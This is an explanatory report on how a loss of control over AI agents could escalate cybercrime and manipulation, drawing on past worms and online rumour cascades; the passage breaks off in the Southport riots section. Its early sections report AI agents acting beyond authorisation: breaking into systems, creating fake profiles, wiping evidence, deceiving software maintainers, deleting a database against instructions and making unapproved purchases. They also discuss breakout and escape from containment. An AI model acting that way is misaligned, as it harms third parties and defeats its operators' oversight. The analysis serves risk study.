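# How cybercrime and social manipulation could escalate after a loss of control over advanced AI

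## What does it mean to lose control of an AI system, and what harm could follow?

Loss of control over AI means that people can no longer promptly direct, constrain or stop an AI system. For years researchers discussed it mainly as a danger of future systems, but it came closer in the summer of 2026. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, describes several incidents in which AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, broke through the boundaries of their tasks and acted against real computer systems without specific authorisation. If AI systems did this faster than people could find and stop them, they would likely cause familiar harms such as break-ins, theft, fraud, disrupted services and the manipulation of people, at a scale and speed that criminals have rarely managed by hand.

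### Agents, break-ins and deception

An AI model on its own produces text, images or code. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes agents from earlier AI by their ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. An agent is uncontrolled when it acts outside its authorisation while its operator (whoever runs it) is not directing it and cannot promptly stop it.

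Many developers keep their best models on servers they control, so they can cut off a user or shut a model down. But anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights) and run it, so no company can switch it off. The Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability.

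Computer break-ins usually start with a vulnerability (a flaw that lets an outsider misuse a system) or a stolen credential (a password, key or token that proves a right of access). An exploit is a method of taking advantage of a vulnerability. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, puts the yearly damage from cybercrime and malicious software in the trillions of dollars but calls it largely manageable, because much of defence consists of finding flaws as soon as attackers do and patching them. AI has made finding flaws faster. According to the Singapore Consensus, new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, which helps the software's owners if they patch quickly and attackers if they don't.

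A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. The AI equivalent is self-replication, in which an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another computer.

Social manipulation means changing what people believe or do by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. It ranges from defrauding one pensioner to campaigns against a whole public. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most capable AI models, uses a narrower category, "harmful manipulation", which covers only the targeting of large populations or of decision-makers in high-stakes positions. This is too narrow for crime, because a thief often needs to fool only one person in an accounts department.

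Invoice fraud combines hacking with deception. A criminal gets the password to a building firm's email account and quietly reads the correspondence. When the firm is about to bill a customer, the criminal writes to the customer from the firm's real address, in its usual tone, and says that its bank details have changed. The break-in supplies the address and the timing, but the customer, who is authorised to make the payment, sends the money because they believe the lie. AI agents have already tried a similar combination. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute in which agents tried to trick people into adding malicious code to a publicly maintained software project.

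### Whether control can be regained

Definitions of loss of control have much in common but differ in how they treat recovery. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defined the term as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2025 Singapore Consensus used nearly the same words. Under that wording, an incident that engineers can clearly end is not a loss of control, even if it causes harm.

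The 2026 editions similarly separate loss of control from present events. The Singapore Consensus describes AI behaviour that undermines control as a major practical obstacle to safety testing and an early warning of loss-of-control scenarios, so it treats the scenarios themselves as still in the future. The 2026 Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use, which includes cyberattacks, scams and manipulation carried out by people.

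The European code defines loss of control more broadly, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not they can regain that ability. It lists irreversibility only among the features that contribute to a systemic risk, alongside speed and the power to set off chain reactions. The essential features are a link to the most advanced capabilities, a significant impact on the EU market, and the potential for that impact to spread at scale. A loss of control that lasted a weekend could therefore qualify if it did enough damage.

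Two incidents that Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use as test cases show how much these definitions differ. In one, a coding agent wiped a company's production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. In the other, a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, and it bought the product without asking. Taken literally, the European definition covers both incidents because people could not reliably direct the system, while the Safety Report's 2025 definition covers neither because people had no trouble regaining control. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes furthest. It treats behaviour contrary to a system's instructions as sufficient for a loss of control, so the database deletion alone would qualify.

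Stix and colleagues argue against reading the European text so literally. They point out that the concrete disaster scenarios in the literature all describe far greater damage, and that the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which entails an impact on the market. The second argument is much stronger. People who write AI scenarios pick catastrophes because they are worth writing about, so their choice is weak evidence of what the code's drafters had in mind.

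When harm grows over time, how quickly people regain control matters more than whether they eventually can. If an operator needs three days to stop a system and the harm multiplies by the hour, most of the damage may occur in those three days. The definition at the start therefore includes the word "promptly" and applies whether or not control later returns.

### Three degrees of severity

Stix and colleagues sorted outcomes by degree rather than picking one definition. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They placed these on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves both preventing the AI system from doing more damage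 and halting the damaging process it has already set off. For example, switching off an agent that has leaked a hospital's passwords does not stop the people who are now using them.

| Degree | Outcome | Boundary | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, hard but possible to contain | From about $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe | 8 |
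| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 American risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more. The Apollo team adjusted that figure for inflation. The team does not count deviation as loss of control.

The chart has two limitations. The team lacked separate data for severity and persistence, so it used the same cost estimate for both. As a result, the chart cannot show an event that is mild but long-lasting, or severe but brief. Also, the least costly of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion, roughly twenty times the lower boundary, so none of them describes what a small case of bounded loss of control would look like.

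Escalating cybercrime and manipulation fall mostly under "bounded". The eight scenarios in that category include a cybersecurity incident, a case of human manipulation and two disruptions of critical infrastructure. In one scenario, by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal. The case counts as bounded because recovery, though slow, does happen.

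Such an event could start far below the $1.4 billion line, as a deviation in which one agent misbehaves on a few machines, and then grow until it crosses that line. Stix and colleagues warn that a scenario may cascade from one degree into the next, and that it may be very hard to identify when people lost control.

### Who has lost control of what

Newspapers use "rogue AI" and "out of control" for at least three situations, which call for different remedies.

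**An agent acts against its operator's wishes.** The operator is a company, a laboratory or a private user who meant no harm. Fortune (2026) describes how, in tests at the AI Security Institute, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. The institute established this when it investigated, by which time the activity had been "sustained", in its own word. Not everyone agrees that such agents act against their operators' wishes. Fortune quotes a sceptic who said of a case involving Anthropic that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". IST, however, found that nobody had specifically authorised the actions. Both can be true if an agent pursues the goal it was given by a route that its operator would have forbidden, had the operator thought of it. The sceptic has a fair point about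 motive, since an AI needs no ambitions of its own to act this way, but the motive makes little difference to the people harmed. A well-meaning operator in this situation at least has access to the machines, so much depends on how soon that operator notices.

**A criminal or a state loses control of an agent it released.** The harm is deliberate at first and undirected later. This has happened for decades with computer worms that spread further than their creators intended. An agent could be worse because it can change its methods when it meets obstacles. Whoever released the agent is best placed to stop it but has strong reasons not to come forward. The case fits badly into the Safety Report's division between malicious use and malfunction because it begins as malicious use and ends as malfunction.

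**A developer can lose control of a model that people still direct, either because someone steals the weights or because the developer publishes them.** The Singapore Consensus notes that the risks of an open-weight model spread internationally and irreversibly after release, and that users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. The developer can no longer recall the model, but every running copy may still have an operator who steers it and can turn it off. Crimes that operators commit with these copies are not loss of control under the definition used here, because people still direct the model. Open weights do make a later loss of control harder to stop, since no company could cut off an uncontrolled agent built on them.

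Official language often treats theft and escape together. The European Commission's glossary has one entry, "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", that covers both an unauthorised person removing a model from secure storage and the model removing itself. A security team might well use the same safeguards against both. But theft and escape are very different evidence of how close an escalation without human direction is, and most of the evidence to date concerns people who use AI to do harm.

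Sourbut, writing in October 2026, sorts rogue activity by what the AI does, regardless of its reasons. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or trickery. Breaking out means getting past the AI's own containment. Both had happened by then, and Sourbut's running example is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the spring and summer of 2026. Full escape and insider infiltration remained hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

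The difference between breaking out and full escape matters most for escalation. An agent that has broken out of a test may still depend on its developer's computers, in which case the developer can stop it by shutting them down. That no longer works once an AI keeps itself running elsewhere. Infiltration worries security planners for another reason, which is that an insider already has legitimate access, so there may be no break-in to detect. The European code asks developers to guard against AI models as insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees and spies.

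### Escalation

Harm escalates when it grows faster than the response to it. Even very large harm may not be escalating. If a fraud ring takes the same sum every month, for example, banks, insurers and police can plan for the loss.

Small differences in timing can decide which of the two occurs. Imagine a worm with a doubling time of one hour, meaning that the number of infected machines doubles every hour, and defenders who can clean 100 machines at the end of each hour. If they start when 80 machines are infected, 60 are left after one hour, 20 after two, and none after three. If they start at 120, the count rises to 140, then 180, then 260, and exceeds 20,000 after ten hours. The worm takes about 35 minutes to get from 80 to 120. Those minutes are part of the detection lag, the time between the start of harmful activity and its discovery by someone able to act on it. In practice, defenders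 improve as they work and worms run out of targets, so the example exaggerates, but it shows why a response that works well against a small outbreak can fail completely against a slightly larger one.

Institutions mostly respond more slowly. The European code gives a developer up to five days to report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if the result is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A company can act before it reports, but both periods begin only when it becomes aware of its model's part in the incident, so the time taken to detect it adds to the delay.

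Whether loss of control could lead to a runaway of this kind therefore depends on how fast the harm can grow, what limits it, and how anyone would notice in time. Past worms, rumours and AI agents give some evidence of its speed. The limit might be a shortage of vulnerable machines, the cost of computing power, or the defenders. Noticing in time requires indicators, which are measurable signs whose changes suggest that escalation is more or less likely to be under way. IST has laid some groundwork with a graded scale for loss-of-control risk, on which it placed three of the 2026 incidents at Level 2.

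## How fast have computer worms spread, and what stopped them?

Computer worms provide the best record of harmful software that nobody could control once it was running. Five of them, released between 1988 and 2017, did enough damage to become standard cases in computer security. People wrote all five without AI, but the outbreaks show how quickly self-copying software can spread through a network and how slowly people react. The fastest worm infected almost every machine it could before anyone began to block it.

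### The Morris worm, 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the internet. The internet linked about 60,000 computers at the time. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction for the release, Morris wanted to show how weak network security was. He wanted the worm to spread widely while using so little computing time that nobody would notice.

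Several copies of the worm on one machine would slow it down and attract attention, so Morris designed new copies to check for an existing one and stop running if they found it. Administrators could have kept the worm out by faking the result of that check, so he had the worm ignore the result one time in seven. This precaution backfired because copies reached the same machines far more often than he had expected, and even at one in seven they piled up until computers crashed.

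The worm reached a machine at MIT at about 6 p.m., and people at Stanford discovered it three hours later, according to *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003) by Spafford, a Purdue University computer scientist who helped fight the worm. By early morning it had infected thousands of computers, according to *Internet Computer Virus*, a 1989 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Going from one infected machine to two thousand takes 11 doublings, so the number of infected machines probably doubled about once an hour.

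Programmers at Berkeley sent out a first, partial fix before 6 a.m. and had patches for all the flaws by about 9 p.m. that day. Distributing patches and warnings was harder because they had to travel over the network that the worm was clogging. Spafford emailed a warning at 8:18 a.m., but it didn't reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m. Many sites disconnected from the internet, which protected them but cut them off from the fixes. Even so, most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening, two days after its release.

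To help stop the worm, Morris phoned a friend at Harvard, who anonymously posted instructions at 3:34 a.m., but the message took more than a day to get through. Morris had no other way to stop the worm. Spafford points out that the program contained nothing to halt its spread, and he doubts that Morris released it by accident or meant it to stay small. If Spafford is right, Morris intended the worm to spread but lost control of how fast it did.

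No organisation was responsible for counting the computers the worm infected, so the true number will probably never be known. A Harvard researcher who asked users across the internet put the total at 1,000 to 3,000, or roughly 2% to 5% of the internet, while Spafford gives 3,000 to 6,000. The evidence for the common claim that the worm infected 10% of the internet is weak. GAO traced the usual figure of 6,000 machines to press reports, which had reportedly taken MIT's estimate that 10% of its own computers were infected and applied it to the whole network. But the worm ran on only two families of computer, and other sites had different proportions of them.

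The cost is just as uncertain, with the Harvard researcher estimating losses of between $100,000 and $10 million. The bottom of that range is too low, since two government laboratories reported a combined $172,500, mostly in staff time. The worm destroyed no files, though experts told GAO that a few changes to the program would have let it erase files or stay hidden for weeks.

The outbreak also led to the first computer emergency response team. At a meeting six days after the release, specialists concluded that an informal circle of Unix experts had stopped the worm, and they recommended a permanent crisis centre. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University only after an intruder broke into a military network on 29 November. CERT covered only two of the networks that made up the internet. By 2003, Spafford considered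 its value in emergencies questionable because its warnings came out weeks or months after the same news had appeared on mailing lists.

### Code Red, 2001

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. Its first version spread slowly because of a flaw. On 19 July someone released a corrected but otherwise almost identical version, which infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, according to *Code-Red* (2002) by Moore, Shannon and claffy. At its peak, the worm infected more than 2,000 machines a minute.

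Estimates of Code Red's doubling time differ. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) fitted a growth curve in which each infected machine at first found about 1.8 others an hour, which implies a doubling time of about 23 minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) put it at about 37 minutes. At either rate, most of the growth could have happened within a morning.

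The worm stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed every copy to switch to flooding the White House website with traffic. Staniford and colleagues found that, a few hours earlier, it had already nearly run out of vulnerable machines to infect. Moore and colleagues agree that growth was slowing but think the worm would have infected more machines with more time.

The off switch depended on each computer's own clock. Some clocks were wrong, so a few machines kept the worm active until 1 August, when it was programmed to start spreading again. It infected about 275,000 machines that day, roughly three-quarters of the July total, although administrators had almost two weeks to install a patch and the news media had predicted the worm's return.

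Moore and colleagues measured how few owners had patched their machines. Every day from 24 July, they tested 10,000 machines chosen at random from those infected on 19 July. The patched share rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day before the second outbreak, and climbed from 32% to 64% only after the worm was spreading again. These tests checked the machines directly, so they are better evidence than the estimate by Staniford and colleagues, who inferred from the worm's slower growth in August that owners had already fixed more than half of the machines.

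Many owners probably did not know they needed the patch. The number of active infections rose at about eight each morning and fell in the evening, which is typical of office computers but not of web servers, which run all night. Moore and colleagues suspect that people were running web server software without knowing it. Language also affected patching. By mid-August about 66% of the infected machines in the United Kingdom had the patch, compared with 13% in China.

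The research firm Computer Economics estimated that the clean-up cost more than $2.6 billion, including the damage from later strains. Industry estimates like this give an order of magnitude at best. Counts of infected machines can also be too high if they cover more than a day, because internet providers reassign addresses and one infected computer can appear many times. In the first half of August, Moore and colleagues saw two million internet addresses spreading the worm, but never more than about 143,000 in any ten minutes.

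### Slammer and the forecast of 2002

Staniford and colleagues also used their study of Code Red to forecast that a better-designed worm, with more preparation by its author, could infect most vulnerable machines in between a few minutes and an hour. They called this a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's fifteen minutes of fame. A still better-prepared worm might need only tens of seconds, too little time for any person to respond.

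The SQL Slammer worm tested the forecast within a year. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, according to Moore and colleagues. That pace would turn one infected machine into 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the infected machines were sending so much traffic that they competed for network capacity. Even so, within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of the machines it could reach.

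Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infections, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. The operators were lucky that Slammer's traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. If it had resembled ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm did.

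Slammer contained no code to destroy or steal anything, but its traffic alone disrupted cash machines, led airlines to cancel flights and knocked out data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues describe in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). They observed at least 75,000 infected machines, far fewer than Code Red had infected. They worried more about a worm that spread this fast and then went silent. If Slammer had stopped after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found.

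The 2002 forecast of worm speed was right, and perhaps too cautious. *The math behind Flash Worms*, a blog post, quotes a 2004 follow-up in which Staniford, Moore, Paxson and Weaver revisited their estimate that a worm could infect a million machines in under 30 seconds. "We grossly over-estimated," they wrote. In their new simulation, based on measured internet delays, a worm reached 95% of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds. That result assumes the attacker already knows where every vulnerable machine is, so it shows how fast a worm could spread over the network but not how easy such an attack would be.

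After Slammer, Moore and colleagues advised treating fast worms as "standard tools in an attacker's arsenal", but attackers mostly did not use them. The 2002 paper had also warned of a slow, inconspicuous worm that could take over more than ten million machines, which was closer to what followed. From late 2008, the Conficker worm took over millions of Windows computers, and its controllers made little visible use of them.

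### WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017

Worms returned to the headlines in 2017, using an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had lost control of. The NSA had discovered a vulnerability in Windows and built the exploit, later known as EternalBlue, to attack it. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, and the NSA could not recall it.

WannaCry, ransomware that locked victims' files and demanded money for their release, appeared on 12 May. It locked hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service (NHS), according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). Hospitals cancelled appointments and turned ambulances away. The Department of Health and Social Care later put the cost to the NHS at £92 million.

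Marcus Hutchins, a British security specialist, stopped the worst of the outbreak within hours, partly by luck. He noticed that the worm tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, so he registered it to track the infections. Copies of the worm that received an answer from the address shut down, so he had triggered an off switch without knowing it existed. This did not help people whose files the worm had already locked, but it gave everyone else time to patch.

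NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers, whom the US and British governments identified as Russian military intelligence, hid it in an update to a Ukrainian tax program, so they were apparently targeting companies doing business in Ukraine. But multinationals with a Ukrainian office also used the program, and the worm spread around the world through their internal networks. The shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million. Guan and colleagues, citing the journalist Andy Greenberg, put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Greenberg also reported that the worm brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds.

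NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It had no worldwide off switch. It spread mainly through connected company networks instead of searching the open internet, so it stopped spreading when it reached the edges of those networks or when staff unplugged machines. Maersk then spent about ten days reinstalling thousands of servers and tens of thousands of computers.

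It is unclear whether the attackers misjudged how far NotPetya would spread or did not care, so it is weaker evidence of lost control than the Morris worm, whose author tried to stop it. By cost alone, both NotPetya and Code Red passed the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues use as the lower boundary of a bounded loss of control, even though neither worm could plan or change its methods.

### Why the patches came first and failed anyway

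In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the vulnerability that both of that year's worms exploited, about two months before WannaCry and more than three before NotPetya. Patches had also come out before two earlier worms, 23 days before Code Red and about six months before Slammer. Morris's worm was the only one of the five for which defenders had to write the main fixes during the outbreak.

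A patch protects a computer only if someone installs it. A large organisation has to find every affected computer, check that the patch will not break anything and restart machines that people are using. Hospitals ran old versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer routinely patched, and some medical equipment depended on those versions. In 1988 GAO found similar weaknesses at universities, where researchers often looked after the computers part-time and many cared little about security. Spafford adds that some sites lacked the money or expertise to change their systems, and compares blaming them to blaming an arson victim for not building a fireproof house.

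NotPetya also collected credentials from the computers it infected and used them to enter others. A single unpatched machine could therefore expose a network even if every other machine had the patch.

Guan and colleagues argue that worms have so far carried a fixed set of exploits, so patching the flaws those exploits use has been enough to interrupt their spread. AI-driven worms, they argue, could look for another way in. Patching did work against past worms over weeks and months, but it worked much less well during the outbreaks themselves, when most of the damage occurred. It came too late to limit Slammer at all, and it had barely begun to help against Code Red when the worm switched itself off.

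### Why fast worms became rare

Random computers became harder for worms to reach after 2004. That year Microsoft released a major update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall, a filter for unwanted connections, by default. Home routers had a similar effect because they hide the computers behind them from the rest of the internet. People who unknowingly ran a web server, as many of Code Red's victims had, were now much less likely to expose it to the internet.

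Automatic updates also helped by reducing the number of vulnerable machines without relying on owners to read the news. A smaller pool of targets slows a worm that searches at random, because more of its attempts fail. A faster worm can partly make up for this. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour, although attackers had previously considered such small groups poor targets.

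Criminals also had less reason to write fast worms. A worm that floods the internet attracts the attention of police, journalists and security companies, while a criminal who rents out hijacked computers earns money only as long as the owners don't notice. Extortion also pays better when the attacker chooses the victim. The attackers behind WannaCry collected only about $140,000 in ransom from their worldwide outbreak. In 2021 one American company, Colonial Pipeline, paid a ransomware gang about $4.4 million.

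These changes happened over roughly the same years, so nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed. Firewalls and updates would obstruct an uncontrolled AI agent like any other intruder, but an agent pursuing a badly specified goal might not share the preference for stealth and profit, which restrains only attackers who have it. The technical barriers also have limits. Once inside a company's firewall, the 2017 worms could spread through networks whose computers accepted connections from one another almost as freely as in 1988.

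### The exception: worms in software packages

Since 2025, worms have avoided many of these barriers by spreading through packages, ready-made software components that other people publish and maintain. Programmers build much of their software from packages, and their tools download new versions automatically. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began to spread through npm, the main public library of packages for the JavaScript programming language. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm stole credentials from the computer. If any of those credentials allowed publishing, the worm released infected versions of the programmer's own packages.

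The worm compromised more than 500 packages. A second wave in November 2025 affected hundreds more, and further self-spreading attacks on packages followed in 2026. The attacks reached beyond the infected packages, since thousands of other programs may depend on a single popular one. Attackers can also use the stolen credentials to do harm long after the infected package is removed.

A firewall offers little protection against package worms because the victim's own computer requests the infected package. Automatic updating can increase the risk by delivering the infected version before anyone has examined it. NotPetya also arrived through a trusted update in 2017, but the attackers had to break into the supplier themselves, whereas the package worms turned each compromised programmer into a new supplier of infected packages.

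Worms that spread through npm have a weakness that Code Red and Slammer lacked, because a single company, GitHub, runs npm. If defenders notice a worm in time, GitHub can remove the infected packages for everyone and cancel the credentials the worm uses to publish. Removing the packages does not clean computers that have already installed them.

### Speed, response and brakes compared

Growth in most of these cases ended for reasons that had little to do with planned defence. Slammer ran short of network capacity and then of machines to infect, and the attackers themselves had built both off switches. People did best against the Morris worm, which spread slowly enough to give them a night and a day to respond. The table gives the nearest available measure where no doubling time exists, and the Morris figure is the rough estimate made above.

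| Worm | Doubling time or nearest measure | Human response time | Brake that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | About an hour | First partial fix in about 12 hours, most sites clean in two days | Patching and disconnection |
| Code Red, 2001 | 23 to 37 minutes | About a third of infected machines patched before the second outbreak, 13 days later | Near-saturation and a built-in off switch, then patching |
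| Slammer, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | Blocking within an hour, after the worm had infected nearly all its targets | Network limits, then saturation |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Hundreds of thousands of systems within days | Hours | A built-in off switch that an outsider triggered, then patching |
| NotPetya, 2017 | One bank's network in 45 seconds | About ten days to rebuild at Maersk | The edges of company networks, and disconnection |
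| Package worms, 2025–2026 | Hundreds of packages per wave | Hours to days | Removal of packages and cancellation of credentials |

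## How fast have rumours, panics and manipulation spread online?

Rumours on social media can reach millions of people within hours. They do harm only when people believe them and act on them, whereas a worm runs automatically on every vulnerable machine it reaches. The harm from a rumour can follow within seconds, after a day or more, or not at all. Four cases between 2013 and 2024 have timelines good enough to distinguish how fast the message spread from how fast the harm followed. People caused all four, and none depended on AI.

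### A false tweet and a brief market fall, 2013

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, to claim falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that the hackers had first sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up their passwords, to AP's corporate network. As in invoice fraud, the hackers used a break-in to make a lie appear to come from a trusted source.

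Share prices began to fall almost immediately. The Dow Jones index dropped about 143 points, or 1%, and KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly wiped $136.5 billion off the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. AP published a correction at 1:12 p.m. (Associated Press, 2013), and prices recovered within minutes. Users had retweeted the false post about 4,000 times by the time Twitter suspended the account, about 15 minutes after the post appeared (ABC News, *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House*, 2013).

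The post got only four thousand retweets, and most came too late to matter. The harm was fast because a few traders, and probably some automated trading programs, acted on the original post. It is hard to tell how much the programs contributed. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* explains that the fall happened too quickly, and trading firms keep their algorithms too secret, for confident claims about its cause.

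The correction worked because the claim was easy to check. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that AP's own news wire had never carried the story. The White House press secretary soon told reporters that the president was fine. The $136.5 billion was a loss on paper that mostly disappeared when prices recovered. Only people who sold near the bottom lost money, and those who bought from them gained the same amount.

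### The run on Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. On 8 March 2023, its parent company announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion in capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, a quarter of the bank's deposits. They had asked to withdraw another $100 billion by 10 March, when California's bank regulator closed the bank, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

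Unlike the AP tweet, the alarm about SVB was largely justified. Rising interest rates had cut the value of bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity, leaving it with $15.2 billion in unrealised losses at the end of 2022, nearly as much as its total capital of $15.5 billion.

A bank invests or lends most of the money it takes in, so it can't repay everyone at once. Depositors who expect others to withdraw have good reason to withdraw first, even if they think the bank is sound. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out this logic in 1983. It applied strongly to Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) because federal insurance generally covered only $250,000 per depositor, which left 94% of the bank's deposits uninsured. Someone who wants to start a run therefore only has to convince depositors that others are about to withdraw.

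Twitter was one place where depositors could see others leaving Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). Tweets with SVB's stock ticker jumped at about 9 a.m. Eastern time on 9 March, roughly two and a half hours before tweets that used the bank's name did (Cookson and Schiller, 2023, *Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank*). This order suggests that investors raised the alarm before depositors did.

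In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter made the wider panic worse. They compared American banks that Twitter users had often discussed before the run with banks they had discussed less. They had no daily withdrawal figures, so they measured the panic by falls in share prices. In the 2025 revision of their paper, the much-discussed banks lost 4.3 percentage points more of their market value. Heavy tweeting also predicted further losses over the following hours, especially at already vulnerable banks.

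Cookson and colleagues changed their findings between versions of the paper. In their June 2023 draft, they estimated the extra loss at 6.6 points and found that negative tweets made share prices fall immediately. In the revision, they attribute the effect to the amount of attention and find that negative sentiment did not amplify the risk of a run. The revised explanation fits Diamond and Dybvig's reasoning, since a depositor who sees a bank's name everywhere can guess that other depositors have seen it too.

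Gam, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times*, found a similar pattern between 2009 and 2022, before SVB failed. They studied the less stable kinds of deposit, which customers tend to move when a bank's profits fall. This reaction was 74% stronger at the third of banks with the most Twitter attention than at the third with the least. Banks that attract attention may differ in other ways, but the effect remained when the researchers compared similar banks and when they used Twitter's 2017 increase in the maximum length of tweets as a natural experiment.

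Twitter still may not explain why the run on SVB was so fast. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) points out that large companies could already move money electronically in 1984, when Continental Illinois lost 30% of its funding in ten days. SVB was different because its depositors knew one another and shared the same investors, who advised them to withdraw. At Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, only 1,600 withdrawals removed 20% of deposits within hours. Private messages to a few finance directors could be enough to cause a run of this kind, without any public post.

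The regulator stopped the run on SVB by closing the bank. On 12 March the government guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature, which gave customers of other banks some hope of similar protection. But the panic continued at First Republic, a San Francisco bank that lost 57% of its deposits within about two weeks and failed on 1 May.

### Kidnapping rumours in India, 2018

In 2018, false warnings about gangs of child kidnappers spread across India on the private messaging service WhatsApp. One widely shared video showed two men on a motorcycle snatching a child from the street. The clip came from a child-safety film made in Karachi, Pakistan, and someone had cut the ending, in which the men return the child.

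IndiaSpend, an Indian data-journalism site, counted 69 mob attacks over such rumours between January 2017 and early July 2018. The attacks killed 33 people. On 1 July 2018, a crowd in the Maharashtra village of Rainpada beat five travelling beggars to death. Rumours often circulated for weeks before an attack, but crowds could form within minutes.

Crowds also used messages to pursue people. On 13 July, villagers in the state of Karnataka became suspicious of several friends who had offered chocolates to children. The friends drove away, but the villagers sent a warning ahead on WhatsApp. A crowd farther along the road stopped the car and killed one of the friends, a software engineer named Mohammed Azam.

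Correcting these rumours was slow and sometimes dangerous. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that the company can't read them, and a rumour in a private group has no public page where anyone can post a correction. On 28 June, a mob in the north-eastern state of Tripura killed a man whom the state government had hired to travel between villages and deny the rumours over a loudspeaker.

In July 2018 WhatsApp began to label forwarded messages and announced that users in India could forward a message to only five chats at once, down from about 250. The company extended the limit worldwide in January 2019 and later reported that forwarding had fallen by 25%. In 2020 it set a limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already been forwarded many times, and reported a 70% drop in such messages.

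These are the company's own figures, and they count messages rather than attacks. Killings appear to have become rarer after July 2018, but police were also arresting suspects and running awareness campaigns, so it is unclear how much the limit contributed. Similar rumours led to a new wave of mob attacks in northern India in the summer of 2019, when the limit was already in force. Philipe Melo and colleagues simulated the restrictions that year and found that these would delay a message considerably but would not stop a very contagious one.

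### The riots after the Southport murders, 2024

Shortly before noon on 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old attacked a children's dance class in Southport, north-west England, and killed three girls. That afternoon, users of X (formerly Twitter) began sharing a false name for the attacker and claiming he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. By 3 p.m. the next day, X users had mentioned the name more than 30,000 times, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism.

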